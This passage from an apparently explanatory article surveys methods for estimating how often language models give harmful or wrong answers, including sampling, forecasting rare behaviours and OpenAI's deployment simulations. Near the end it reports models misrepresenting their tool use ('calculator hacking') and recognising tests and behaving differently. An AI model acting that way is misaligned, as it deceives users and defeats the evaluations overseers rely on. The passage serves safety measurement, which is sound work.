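Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest score, so a given prompt always led to the same output. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, and the same prompt can then lead to a good answer on one occasion and a bad one on another. If P(x) is the probability of prompt x and p(x) is the chance that a sampled answer to it is bad,

violation probability = Σ P(x) × p(x), summed over all prompts.

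Two models can have the same violation probability for different reasons. Suppose model A always answers badly on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, while model B has a 0.1% chance of a bad answer on every prompt. Someone who sends one random prompt has the same 0.1% risk with either model. But if users send each prompt 1,000 times, 0.1% of prompts will get at least one bad answer from A, compared with about 63% from B. Removing the bad prompts would fix only A, because every prompt carries the same risk with B.

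Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them, without using any tricks to get around that training. For each request, they compared the answer formed by always choosing the most likely next token with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

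| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, rare mistakes by the judge could matter a lot. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even for a perfectly safe model. But the figure for Olmo-3-7B is only 18%, which suggests that such mistakes are not the main explanation. If the judge makes them equally often for every model, they can account for at most 18% of requests, far fewer than the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

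Taking 10,000 samples for every prompt requires a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the answers. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas plain sampling would have about a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

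Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful answer. Rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated chance was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the most harmful rewording. The violation probability for even a single request therefore depends on how often people use each wording. If one in 25 people used the most harmful rewording of this request and the others had a 0.02% chance, the average would be 1.8%. If one in 1,000 used it, the average would be 0.065%.

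### Different users of the same model

The tasks people give a model vary even more than the wording of their prompts. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) weights a model's success rate on each type of task by how often that type occurs in the operational profile. It gives a range instead of a single number because it also allows for uncertainty about what an assessor should believe before testing.

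In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of yes-or-no questions about short passages correctly, but only 55.2% of multiple-choice questions from a high-school reading test. For a user with 90% yes-or-no questions and 10% high-school questions, the expected score is

0.9 × 90.9% + 0.1 × 55.2% = 87.3%.

With the proportions reversed, the figure is 58.8%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, also in the table, scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the two tests.

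| Share of high-school questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

GPT-4o's error rate is more than three times as high for the last user as for the first. If tasks are independent, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is about 26% for the first user and 0.5% for the last. The mix matters much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its two scores are close together. GPT-4o would be the better choice only for someone whose questions are about 97% or more yes-or-no.

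The 55.2% score may be unreliable. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same test, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues place GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini when they describe their plots for that test, which contradicts their table of scores. The three mixes are also invented. The middle one reflects the sizes of the two sets of questions, and every question within a set counts equally. The distribution is still uniform, but over the questions within a test instead of all possible strings.

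*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that reliability claims should name the users and conditions they cover. Benchmarks often contain difficult questions chosen to expose weaknesses, which makes them useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a particular user will see a failure. The paper gives the example of a customer-support model that may enter service only if its probability of a serious failure per billing conversation is below 2.5%, with 95% confidence. By the 3/n rule, about 120 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough to meet this requirement, provided they resemble the conversations the model will have in service.

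Zhao divides the distribution of prompts into how often each task occurs and how users express it:

violation probability = Σ P(task) × P(wording, given task) × P(bad answer, given wording),

summed over all tasks and wordings. He cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format of the prompts changed the accuracy of one model by up to 76 percentage points. A test with one standard format per task could therefore give the wrong probability even if the mix of tasks were exactly right. The article is a research proposal, and Zhao has not yet tested the whole approach on a working service.

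A system can also combine the answers of several models. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read web pages about chemicals and list the official hazard statements, then kept each statement that at least two models reported. They assumed that 20% of the pages in use would have one statement and 80% would have several. The ranges below reflect different assumptions made before testing, but not the uncertainty from the small number of tests.

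| System | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, from the observed votes | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote is much better than either weaker model but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. On pages with several statements, Gemini failed in 10.1% of runs and Qwen in 42.9%. If these failures are independent, both models fail in about 4.3% of runs, and the calculation counts these as failures of the vote. The program that combines the answers can also fail. If it did so on 5% of pages, the calculated failure rate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and the vote would have little advantage over Gemini alone.

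When Tunctürk and colleagues let the share of single-statement pages vary between 5% and 35%, the range for the vote widened only from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The mix has a small effect because the vote's failure probability differs by only about four points between the two kinds of page. GPT-4o's scores on the two reading tests differ by almost 36 points, so its reliability depends strongly on the mix.

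The study ran each model ten times on each of only nine chemicals, and repeated runs on the same page are not independent. When the team counted each chemical once, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–33.5%, and the calculated range for the vote widened to 4.8–40.7%. These results cannot show whether voting is better or worse than the best model.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to people who send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, try to forecast what the larger number will bring. They measure the chance of a bad answer for each test prompt, even if the model never gave one. With n prompts and one answer to each, the chance of at least one bad answer is

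1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Much of the risk of a bad answer often comes from the few prompts most likely to produce one, so the forecast extrapolates from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. It assumes that −log p, where p is the riskiest prompt's chance of a bad answer, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts typically has a one in a million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and for the riskiest of 100,000 it is 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

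In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the risk from the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which misses responses that give the same information in other words. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

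The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits one curve to all the test prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method of Jones and colleagues. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

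Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and did not test what happens when the distributions differ. In the example above, if the riskiest kinds of prompt were ten times as common in use as in the test, the risk from 10,000 prompts would equal the forecast for 100,000, and the worst chance would rise from 0.2% to 1.7%. People who deliberately look for weaknesses could cause a much larger shift. The experiments also stopped at a few hundred thousand prompts, while popular chatbots receive billions a day.

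### Estimates from real conversations

Companies that run chatbots can avoid inventing a distribution because they have records of what people ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
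2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Use another model to check each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools.
4. Treat the share of answers with each kind as a forecast, and repeat the check on real conversations after release.

Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates, and the logarithms of the forecasts and rates had a correlation of 0.91. This correlation probably makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and even a forecast of no change could correlate strongly with the results. For GPT-5.4, the new method beat a forecast of no change on only 11 of the 20 kinds, and its average score was no better. It did better on the 11 kinds whose rates changed by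 a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change forecast on 8 of them.

Williams and colleagues also compared their method with OpenAI's usual test prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the new method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases. The usual prompts did so in 54%, little better than chance. Both sets of prompts came from real people, but only the new method used a random sample, which reflected how often people send each kind of prompt.

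The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own later conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real service, such as how the tools worked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

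This suggests that the distribution of prompts changed fairly little between two versions of the same product. The average error was a factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data, but 2.44 with 100,000 older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Outside researchers can use WildChat without access to a company's records, but they would not know in advance how much its users differ from a new model's users.

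Language models may also recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests and 5.4% of those from real use. Simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its violations are concentrated on inputs that are common in use and rare in tests. The covariance between the density ratio and the violations is then positive, so the test underestimates the probability of a violation in use.

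The sample leaves out business customers, people who do not allow OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files, so the rates apply only to the remaining conversations. The forecasts cover one answer at a time and depend on a grading model that can make mistakes. Williams and colleagues made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without looking at the results, but they did so after the model's release and with a method they had updated since the release.

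Samples of conversations still usually miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is again importance sampling. But this method can only reweight conversations that people have already had. If a new model can do things that earlier ones could not, people will start asking for them, and the old conversations will contain no examples of these requests.
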